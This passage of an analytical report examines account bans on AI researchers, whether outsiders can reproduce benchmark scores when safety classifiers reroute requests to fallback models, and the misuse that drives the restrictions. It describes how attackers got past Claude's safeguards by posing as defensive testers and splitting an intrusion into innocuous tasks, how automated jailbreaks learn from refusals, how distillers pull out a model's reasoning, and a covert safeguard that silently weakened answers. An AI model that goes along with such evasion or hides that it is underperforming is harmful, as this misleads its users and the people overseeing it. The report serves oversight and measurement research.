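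Other Codex users reported similar trouble. One said on October 12 that OpenAI had banned a four-year-old account after an attempt to use Codex with Reverse Engineer Anything, a tool for taking apart the software in household devices (VPNLab, *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, 2026). The OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote on October 26 that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". *Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. OpenAI's contracts ban reverse engineering of its own services, not of household devices. A week later, another developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning from Codex after a security review of the developer's own code. Claude Code users also complained during those weeks, but about refusals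 rather than lost accounts.

Anthropic reversed its suspension of Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw agent, much faster. On April 10, 2026, Steinberger posted a notice that Anthropic had suspended his account for "suspicious" activity. He had the account back a few hours after the post went viral, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*, which cites TechCrunch. When people asked why he used Claude rather than his employer's models, he replied that he used it only to make sure OpenClaw updates would not break things for Claude users, according to Reece (2026), in *Peter Steinberger temporarily blocked from Claude*. This kind of compatibility testing is similar to an outside evaluator's work, since both involve repeatedly running the same tasks through software that Anthropic did not write.

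### Bans known only from the user's side

In most other cases there is no company statement to compare with the complaint. *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem* describes the ban of its writer, a security professional who had used a personal Claude account for about a year for code review, threat modelling and practice hacking exercises. Anthropic closed the account, cut off API access and blocked the writer's phone number. It refunded the subscription but not the unspent API credit. Almost two months after appealing, the writer had received only an automated message citing "violations of our terms of service". A few weeks into the wait, Anthropic opened a separate appeals form for security professionals, which suggests that it knew its bans were affecting people in that field.

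The writer soon found that OpenRouter still sold access to Claude. A ban by Anthropic therefore may not stop a researcher or an abuser from using the model. But a researcher who switches providers mid-study may no longer be testing quite the same configuration.

*I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* describes how a developer paying €220 a month lost access to Claude Code, which stopped with the message "this organization has been disabled". He had been using one Claude session to write standing instructions for a second, and reporting the second one's mistakes back to the first. The instructions gradually filled up with commands in capital letters. He says he is only guessing that Anthropic's filters took these for prompt injection, which means slipping hostile instructions into the text a model reads. He appealed and wrote to support, but received only a refund notice.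 If he is right, researchers who study how models influence one another would also be at risk, because they routinely produce this sort of text.

Some bans affect a whole organization. In April 2026 an employee of an agricultural technology firm complained in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that Anthropic had suspended about 70 of the firm's users at once. The employee wondered whether questions about fertilizer or GPS satellites had triggered the suspension, but had no way to find out. The firm's API keys kept working and Anthropic sent a renewal bill, but administrators could no longer log in to check spending. Similarly, one student's jailbreak experiment could lock a whole university department out of a shared plan.

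Google restored many of the Antigravity accounts it had disabled in February 2026 for using third-party harnesses, but some users say theirs were not restored. One wrote in *Unresolved outlier after early-March appeals* (2026) that he was still suspended on April 20, although he had stopped using all third-party tools and had appealed several times since early March. Google's subscription support told him it could not escalate suspensions for terms violations. Another user reported in *Account suspended (403 ToS) on Antigravity + Gemini CLI* (2026) that two of his accounts were blocked while a third worked normally in the same setup. He reasonably took this as a sign that the cause was a restriction on the accounts themselves, not his software.

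The best-known case of a ban during critical testing involves the image generator Midjourney. The film artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that the company banned Southen after he published his first results, which showed Midjourney producing near-copies of film stills, and banned him again when he continued from a new account. The timing suggests that the company was reacting to the tests, but it could also have been enforcing its rules against infringing images, which are hard to avoid in a copyright test.

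### Access lost by region or by government order

Some researchers lose access because of where they are. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and it bans accounts that break its region rules, so a lab in Beijing risks losing its account even if its benchmark is harmless. Connecting from an unsupported country can also be one of several warning signs, as it was for a suspected weapons researcher described in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. In June 2026 a US government order cut off far more people. Willison (2026) recounts in *They screwed us* that export controls on Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 led Anthropic to take both offline, after the discovery of what it called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The interruption lasted 19 days, according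 to the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with extra safeguards that send some cybersecurity questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, *The Batch* reports in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A study that began in early June and resumed in July would therefore have tested two different configurations under one name. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers for a time at the government's request, according to Newsday (2026), so other testers had no access.

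### Who goes public, and who never runs the test

None of the people in these cases is an academic safety researcher, but that is only weak evidence that academics are safe from bans. An academic lab that hopes to get its account back, or that depends on the company for free credits, has good reason not to publicize a ban. Some academics may also work through university contracts and settle such problems with a sales representative.

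The public cases are skewed in other ways. Real abusers seldom write blog posts about losing their accounts, so innocent people are probably overrepresented in the published complaints. The complainants rarely know what triggered the ban and tend to blame whatever they were doing at the time. Publicity may also speed up a correction. Steinberger waited hours and log4j waited 11 days, both after posts that attracted wide attention, while the security professional was still waiting after almost two months. But Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in half a year, and nearly all of those reversals must have happened without publicity.

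The risk of a ban can also affect researchers who are never banned. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers fear losing their accounts. A ban can have consequences beyond the research. In *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access*, a discussion of Google's February bans, one commenter worried less about losing the coding tool than about being locked out of a 20-year-old Gmail account.

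Some people appear to have already moved their work elsewhere. VPNLab reports that Matt Brown, a security researcher who tests household devices, is buying hardware to run models himself because the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He recently used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also ran a model on its own machines after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. According to ifeng Tech, Claude refused much of the analysis of the attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 and reconstructed about 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

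Brown and Hugging Face could switch models because any capable one would do. A researcher studying whether Claude's safeguards work has to use Claude. Deterrence therefore harms research about closed models more than research that only uses them, and the harm is harder to see because the researcher may choose another topic.

Anthropic could produce better figures on wrongful bans with fairly little work. It could have people thoroughly review a random sample of banned accounts and publish the share that were banned by mistake. If the true share were around 10%, a sample of about 3,500 would measure it to within one percentage point. That is less than 1% of the number of appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026. To find the share of researchers it wrongly bans, it would also have to let customers declare a research purpose and count the wrongful bans among those who did.

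An outside group could check the result by running ordinary benchmarks from 300 separate accounts, with the company's consent but without telling its enforcement staff which ones. If the company banned none of them, the true ban rate for that kind of work would very likely be below 1%.

To measure deterrence, a study would have to follow researchers from before they choose their projects and record which tests they drop, shrink or move to another model. If the number of published safeguard tests fell for one company's models after a wave of bans but not for its rivals' models, deterrence would be a likely cause. Stronger evidence would come from a lottery in which the company promised a random half of the researchers who applied that it would not suspend their accounts for good-faith work. An outsider could then compare what the two groups went on to test. If they ran much the same tests,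 fear of bans would not be deterring those researchers.

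## Can outsiders reproduce a lab's published scores?

A researcher with a working account and enough money for the runs may still not get the score a company published, because companies often test a different configuration of a model from the one they sell.

OpenAI's o3 model is the best-known example of outsiders getting a different score from the one a lab published. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran the test itself and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger harness (the software that runs the model during a test) or a different selection of the problems. The o3 that OpenAI released also differed from the one it had tested in December, so both figures may have been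 accurate, but only Epoch's was for the version customers could use.

### One model in two configurations

Anthropic has since made this kind of gap easier to study by publishing scores for two configurations of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a technical report released with the models on June 9, explains that the two have the same weights. Anyone can buy Fable 5, which has safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to approved partners.

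Where the card gives scores with and without the safeguards, the safeguards usually make little difference. The last column below shows how much of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, remains in the public version.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the lead that Fable keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 97% |
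| SWE-bench Verified (an easier set of the same kind) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 93% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Toolathlon (office and web tools) | 61.7% | 61.7% | 59.9% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 30% |

Many other tests in the card have a Mythos score but no Fable score, including most of the mathematics, physics and web research tests. On launch day, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the published results "aren't necessarily the scores that the public will get".

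Some benchmarks trigger Anthropic's safeguards far more often than ordinary use does. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledges that they are tuned conservatively and catch some harmless requests. The safeguard classifiers intervened in 20.9% of Fable's Terminal-Bench runs. They also flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in attacking a browser component.

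For that reason, Anthropic publishes cybersecurity scores only for Mythos. In one test, Mythos turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits 88.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A Fable customer who repeated the test would get something close to the Opus result, and so couldn't check the 88.4% figure. The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 with Anthropic's permission and found them about as good at cyber tasks as the previous Mythos model. This supports Anthropic's general description, but not the 88.4% figure.

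### What happens to a flagged request

In the Claude app, a request that triggers one of these classifiers automatically goes to the most recent Opus model, which in June was Opus 4.8. The app then shows which model answered, so someone testing by hand gets an answer and knows which model it came from.

By default, the API blocks the request and returns a refusal with a reason. Customers can write code that tries another model, or switch on a fallback that runs on Anthropic's servers and notes the change of model in the response. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is always on, and the session log records each use.

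This default could mislead someone repeating a benchmark. Anthropic's 84.3% for Fable on Terminal-Bench includes runs that Opus finished. Suppose an outsider left the API at its default and counted every blocked run as a failure. If the remaining 79.1% of runs matched Mythos's average of 88.0%, the outsider's score would be about 70% (0.791 × 88.0). The outsider might conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated by 14 or 15 points, when the gap came only from how each treated refusals.

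Anthropic has used two methods to score tasks where safeguards intervene. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Fable a zero on such tasks in OSWorld 2.0. In most of the other tests, an Opus model took over and could still earn the points. A score with safeguards on is hard to interpret unless the tester states which method they used.

A re-run also has to use the same fallback model as the original test. By September Anthropic had released Opus 5, and in its tests of Fable 5.1 it sent biology requests to Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. A re-run of Fable 5 with a newer Opus as its fallback could beat the June score even if Fable itself had not changed.

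### Why Fable lost more than the fallback rate predicts

Anthropic published enough detail about the Terminal-Bench result to check whether fallback explains the gap. In 20.9% of Fable's 445 runs, or about 93, a classifier stopped Fable and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

The simplest assumption is that the flagged runs were typical, and that each was worth what Opus scores on average. Fable's expected score is then a weighted average of the other two:

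0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 69.6 + 17.3 = 86.9%

Fable actually scored 84.3%. The simple assumption explains 1.1 of the 3.7 points between Fable and Mythos. It doesn't explain the other 2.6 points, which equal between 11 and 12 runs.

If the safeguards made no difference to the 352 unflagged runs, the whole 3.7-point gap between Fable and Mythos came from the 93 flagged ones. Fable must then have scored 3.7 ÷ 0.209 = 17.7 points lower than Mythos on those tasks. Opus trails Mythos by only 5.3 points across the full test, so on this assumption fallback lowered scores about three times as much as Opus's average would suggest.

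The classifiers may flag the tasks on which Mythos has the biggest advantage. Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks, and the Firefox result shows how far Mythos can outperform Opus in security. General difficulty wouldn't be enough, because a task that is equally hard for both models would lower both scores and leave the gap unchanged.

Changing models in the middle of a task may also hurt performance. Opus has to work from half-finished files and a plan it didn't make, with part of the time already gone. On ExploitBench the classifiers fired after an average of 27 turns, so the change can come late. Changing models could occasionally help instead, if Fable has already done the hard part.

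Chance is the third candidate. If each figure rests on 445 independent runs, the standard error of the difference between Mythos and Fable, which measures how far luck alone typically moves it, is

√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 445 + 0.843 × 0.157 ÷ 445) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points.

The full gap of 3.7 points is 1.6 times the standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in nine. The unexplained 2.6 points are even weaker evidence of a real difference. But the formula probably overstates the noise, since both models attempted the same tasks, five times each, and models tend to solve a given task nearly always or hardly ever. These figures don't justify dismissing the gap, but a dozen runs are too few to support a theory of mid-task switching.

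An outsider could learn more through the public API, without access to Mythos, provided that the fallback is visible. They would run Fable with fallback on, note which tasks the classifiers flagged, and run Opus 4.8 alone on those tasks from the beginning. If Opus did much better alone than when it took over from Fable, switching would be the main problem. If it did equally badly both ways, the classifiers would be flagging tasks that Opus is poor at.

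### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

Anthropic says that outsiders cannot reproduce some scores in the June card through the public API. For others, the obstacle is clear from how Anthropic ran the test. The causes are safeguards, product limits and retired models, and each would need a different solution.

| Published result | Obstacle | Cause | Nearest check open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
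| GraphWalks, longest problems: Mythos 79.4% and 97.5% on its two tasks | Problems exceed the API's limit of 1 million tokens | Product limit | The 256,000-token problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam without tools: Mythos 59.0% | Some problems need longer than the API's one-hour limit | Product limit | The problems that finish in time |
| ProgramBench: Mythos 84–93%, no Fable score | Cyber classifiers block this kind of task | Safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
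| LAB-Bench FigQA: Mythos 88.9% without tools | Biology classifiers flag some of the images | Safeguards | The images that pass |
| DRACO: Mythos 86.4% | The model that originally graded the answers is gone | Retired model | The ranking of models, not the scores |

The product limits look easiest to fix. GraphWalks fills the model's input with a large network of meaningless labels and asks it to trace connections. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult academic questions. Anthropic could let a few outside testers exceed the product's length and time limits when running these tests, without giving them any help with weapons or hacking. This would take computing power and some engineering.

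Safeguards are a harder problem because they may block a harmless task that requires a skill that can also be used for harm. ProgramBench gives a model a finished program and its documentation and has it write new source code that behaves the same way. Engineers do this with old software whose source code is missing, but attackers also study finished programs to find their weaknesses. FigQA tests models on figures from biology papers, and Anthropic attributes Fable's lower score to classifiers reacting to the images, not to poorer vision. An outsider who didn't know this could easily publish a finding that Fable is bad at reading charts.

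Outsiders may also be unable to reproduce a score because the model that graded the answers has been retired. DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research questions with long answers, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its main grader. That model is no longer available, so Anthropic used its own Opus 4.6 instead. DRACO had found that changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points while leaving the order of the models the same, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not comparable with DRACO's. When Anthropic retires Opus 4.6, nobody outside the company will be able to reproduce its score of 86.4% either. Benchmark designers could avoid this problem by choosing an open-weight grader and keeping a copy, although it might grade less well.

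Some differences between labs' scores and outsiders' scores are unrelated to limits on automated use. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, Anthropic measured Opus 4.8 at 66.2%, while Databricks, the software company that created the test, measured the same model at 48.1%. The scores differed by 18 points because Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text and Databricks supplied them as images.

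Anthropic also failed to reproduce an outsider's results. Surge AI, a data company, tested Fable 5 on GDP.pdf, its set of questions about dense business documents. When Anthropic ran the benchmark, its scores were lower than Surge's. Lack of access can't be the reason, because Anthropic tested Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The gap may be partly due to oversized files, which Surge left out and Anthropic cut short. A failed replication is therefore poor evidence of obstruction until someone has compared the two set-ups. Outsiders can't attempt some replications at all because the company keeps the test private, as Anthropic has with its 294-task finance benchmark.

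### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

For two days in June, one of Fable 5's safeguards acted without notifying users. The launch post listed classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and said users would be told of every fallback. The original system card described another safeguard that wasn't in the post. It covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well, and users would not be told.

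Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, quotes it in full. The methods included changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity while it worked, and lightly retraining it. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

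That small share of all requests could be a large share of the requests from the people affected. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, Fable would have been weakened for at least 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The true proportion was probably lower, because companies that build AI tend to be heavy users.

The card gave a reason for the restriction but, at first, none for the secrecy. Anthropic did not want to speed up rivals whose models might be as dangerous as its own and less well protected. Its contractual ban on building competing models would not stop the companies most willing to break it, but a technical barrier would slow even them.

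Researchers objected strongly, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Lambert, who called the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought it supported the view that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's.

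Safety researchers had a more practical complaint, which was that their work can resemble frontier development. They train small models, study models' internal workings and alter training methods. The essay reports that almost none of the author's friends in the field could tell whether their work would set off the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable. It also points out that users could no longer report false positives, since they wouldn't know about them. Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it make earlier classifiers more accurate.

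There was a serious argument for keeping the safeguard secret. Some automated jailbreaking methods, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute that the essay cites, send thousands of prompts and use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Attackers learn much less if they can't tell when a safeguard has been triggered. But this argument would apply at least as well to requests for cyberattacks, where Anthropic had chosen visible fallback, as the essay also notes.

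Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation of June 11. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It had thought that an invisible one could be narrower, allowing a quick launch with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From then on, it would visibly route flagged requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

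An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that the change might cause more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. One reader of the essay had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader said that the work was good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

### Why hidden weakening is worse for measurement

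That reader's experience shows the problem for anyone trying to measure a model. Suppose Fable scores 70% on a benchmark of machine-learning engineering. It may simply be able to do 70% of the tasks. Or it may be able to do 80%, with a hidden safeguard acting on a fifth of the runs and cutting its success on those to 30%:

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70%

The tester sees the same score in both cases. More runs would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not help the tester decide between the explanations. Reading the individual answers may not help much either. Anthropic says early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which an outsider would naturally have attributed to the model itself.

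If the fallback is visible, the tester can count the affected runs and score the others separately. They can also calculate lower and upper limits for the model's score without intervention by counting every flagged run first as a failure and then as a success. The gap between the limits equals the share of runs flagged, which was 20.9 points for Fable on Terminal-Bench. That range is wide, but the tester can report it. If the safeguard is hidden, the tester doesn't know how many runs it affected and can't set useful limits.

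A tester might still detect hidden weakening by writing pairs of tasks that need the same programming, with one set in an AI training project and the other in something like a payroll system. Consistently lower scores on the AI versions would suggest interference, although the model might be worse at AI engineering for other reasons, such as unfamiliar software. This method takes many extra runs, and a company might treat the non-AI versions as an attempt to get around its safeguards.

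A safeguard added after training can affect an outsider's runs but be absent from the company's own tests. Training also leads every model to hold back in ways users don't see, but those effects are in the weights, so they are present in the company's tests too. Nobody can now measure how much the June safeguard weakened Fable, because that configuration no longer exists.

A later episode shows how much easier fallback is to investigate. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, many users thought it had become less capable. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, an outside benchmarking company concluded within a day that the weights had not changed but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Outsiders can't inspect the weights, so the conclusion about them must have been an inference. But they can count fallbacks, and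 this was enough to explain why the model seemed worse.

### What changed with Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the two-configuration system in its later models and reported more about its effects. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 harder tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo reports that Anthropic, in its announcement, attributed the gap to cyber safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

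This gap is harder to attribute to chance than the one in June. Anthropic made 660 runs with Mythos 5.1 and 990 with Fable 5.1, and reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. The standard error of the difference is between 2.3 and 2.8 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice what chance would typically produce. Anyone who buys Fable 5.1 expecting 60.9% will probably get a lower score, and Anthropic says so in the card.

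Anthropic also published the ProgramBench score that it had withheld for Fable 5 in June. Fable 5 scored 86.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%. Anthropic may have published the score partly because it had adjusted the classifiers. It says they produced fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but still block some harmless work.

The share of runs with a fallback can be misleading. In a separate set of ProgramBench runs, where several copies of Fable 5.1 worked together, Opus 5 took over at least once in 72% of runs but handled under 1% of all turns. In the June Terminal-Bench test, Opus handled the rest of the task after a fallback. Reporting only the share of runs with a fallback would make the ProgramBench results look far more contaminated than the Terminal-Bench ones, though Opus probably did much less of the work in ProgramBench. Testers also need to record the share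 of turns Opus handled. Anthropic advises using these ProgramBench results only to compare ways of organising the copies, not as absolute scores.

Fallback also complicates research on a model's behavior. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in about 720 simulated conversations with its classifiers and fallback switched on, and found slightly worse behavior on several measures than in Mythos 5.1 without fallback. Anthropic attributes this to the fallback models, which are less well behaved. An outside researcher testing whether Fable 5.1 helps people deceive others would therefore be studying two or three models at once, and would have to separate their answers before drawing conclusions about any of them.

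Some of the September results are easier to repeat. Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 on OfficeQA and on a set of legal tasks through the public API with the normal safeguards on, and it named the fallback models. An outsider can buy access to the same configuration, unless Anthropic has changed it since.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they again share one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos through two verification programs. Matching a published score to the right configuration will therefore remain a problem for at least as long as this line of models continues.

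### Outside tests that matched

The restrictions have not stopped outsiders from repeating ordinary coding benchmarks. Harbor, the official maintainer of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the open harness mini-SWE-agent and got 81%. Anthropic ran the same model in the same harness, at the same reasoning setting, and got 83%. If each made 445 runs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

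This was a useful check on Anthropic, which had a motive to make a competitor's model look bad but reported a slightly higher score for it than the independent tester did. The case was also favourable for replication, because both sides used a public harness and a public benchmark, and the classifiers that complicate Fable's results weren't involved.

Anthropic's models also have matching results. The September card compares the company's scores with those on the public leaderboards for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks.

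| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Opus 5, Terminal-Bench-Science | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Fable 5, Terminal-Bench-Science | 24.7% | 21.4% |

Anthropic considers all four differences within the noise, and the standard errors it reports support this. The leaderboard score is higher than the company's in two cases and lower in two, which is consistent with honest measurement and random variation on both sides. The Fable rows matter most because they show that two parties can get similar scores for a model with safeguards when they use the same harness, here Claude Code.

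Other companies measured many of the published scores. For the June card, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran a physics benchmark on Mythos 5 and a set of professional tasks on Fable 5. The coding company Cursor tested Fable 5 in its own product. Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, ranked Fable 5 second to a Google model on financial research, and Anthropic published that result. These tests are more independent than a developer's tests of its own models, but they also depend on who runs them. Cursor draws some of its tasks from its own internal work, and Artificial Analysis could test Mythos 5 only because it had access that most researchers lack.

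Independent groups have continued to measure the newest models. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the model scored a record 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Both groups tested Fable, the version with safeguards. That is the right version to test for customers deciding what to buy, but neither result can be used to check scores that Anthropic reports only for Mythos.

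## Evidence of misuse behind the restrictions

The classifiers and bans that hamper outside testers are aimed at people who do real damage, and companies have published many examples of such misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

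The operators had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive tests, and had split the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate. This worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection. The requests peaked at several operations a second, which confirmed that a program was driving the attack.

An honest tester could show most of these signs. A full Terminal-Bench test would make about seven calls a second at the fastest pace Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows. Security researchers also say they are doing defensive tests, and they use the same open-source tools as the attackers, but they don't break into organizations that never agreed to a test. Anthropic could detect that difference only by following the work across many requests, so the case is a better argument for monitoring what agents do than for slowing them down.

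### Biology, fraud and propaganda

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

One case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was going to carry out the proposed research, which could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had to use two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help.

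The classifiers did little in the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and two projects on toxins went ahead largely without interference. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and the toxin research could also lead to painkillers. Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions.

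Automation was not an important signal in the biology cases. The poxvirus account exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days, but it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. Anthropic mostly cites disguised locations, throwaway email addresses and shared proxy servers, which relay traffic to hide where it comes from. A biosecurity researcher in London could easily set off the same classifier but would have no reason to hide their location, while an honest researcher in Beijing might do so because they can't buy access openly. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

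The same report describes a fraud in which automation was central. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks, and it charged lonely people for the messages. The fraud was hard to recognise from the text because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. A psychologist simulating conversations for a study might write similar ones.

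Many of the misuse cases OpenAI has published required little automation. It banned a Russian group that ran a fake think tank in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The group hid its location with VPNs. Another inquiry began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a wider campaign, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes as reaching relatively small audiences. A propaganda researcher might generate the same posts but would not publish them under a false identity. In August OpenAI also banned accounts that scammers in Cambodia were using for romance and investment fraud, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports. Rate limits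 would have done little to stop most of this activity, because a few well-written messages can be enough for a fraud.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation requires a large volume of exchanges. Since its first report in February, Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns. It attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, about a thousand times as many as it attributed to DeepSeek in February. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training.

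Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI found a campaign against its own models, counting 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but, citing security, published no technical evidence of the link.

These campaigns were enormous in total, but the average account sent very little.

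| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests for ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24–25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| A full Terminal-Bench test in one day | 4,700–18,500 | 1 | 4,700–18,500 |

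Some accounts were busier than average, but a benchmark tester would still send at least five times as much as Alibaba's average account did at its peak. A rate limit strict enough to hinder the distillers would therefore stop the tester first.

Companies look for connections between accounts to detect misuse. Anthropic uses metadata to find proxy networks and tries to trace them to an organization before acting. OpenAI bans entire networks, amounting to thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). A researcher with one account in their own name and a university credit card does not resemble such a network.

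Other signs of distillation are harder to tell from research. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that the signs OpenAI looks for include scoring a model's answers and trying to extract its reasoning. Evaluators have good reasons to do both. Distillers also check whether a company has altered a model to hinder distillation, and outside testers made similar checks when Fable 5 seemed to get worse in July.

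Some of the defences restrict research directly. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. Distillers make such edits to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. But a safety researcher with a new account also can't remove an earlier message, which they might do to test whether it caused Claude to deceive someone.

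Copied models tend to lack safeguards, so it matters which abilities they pick up. Anthropic found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the copied exchanges are about those subjects. OpenAI trained two copies of a small model, one on a stronger model's full reasoning and the other on its summaries and final answers. The copy trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, 新智元 reports. This is a good reason to hide the full reasoning from the public, but not from a trusted evaluator.

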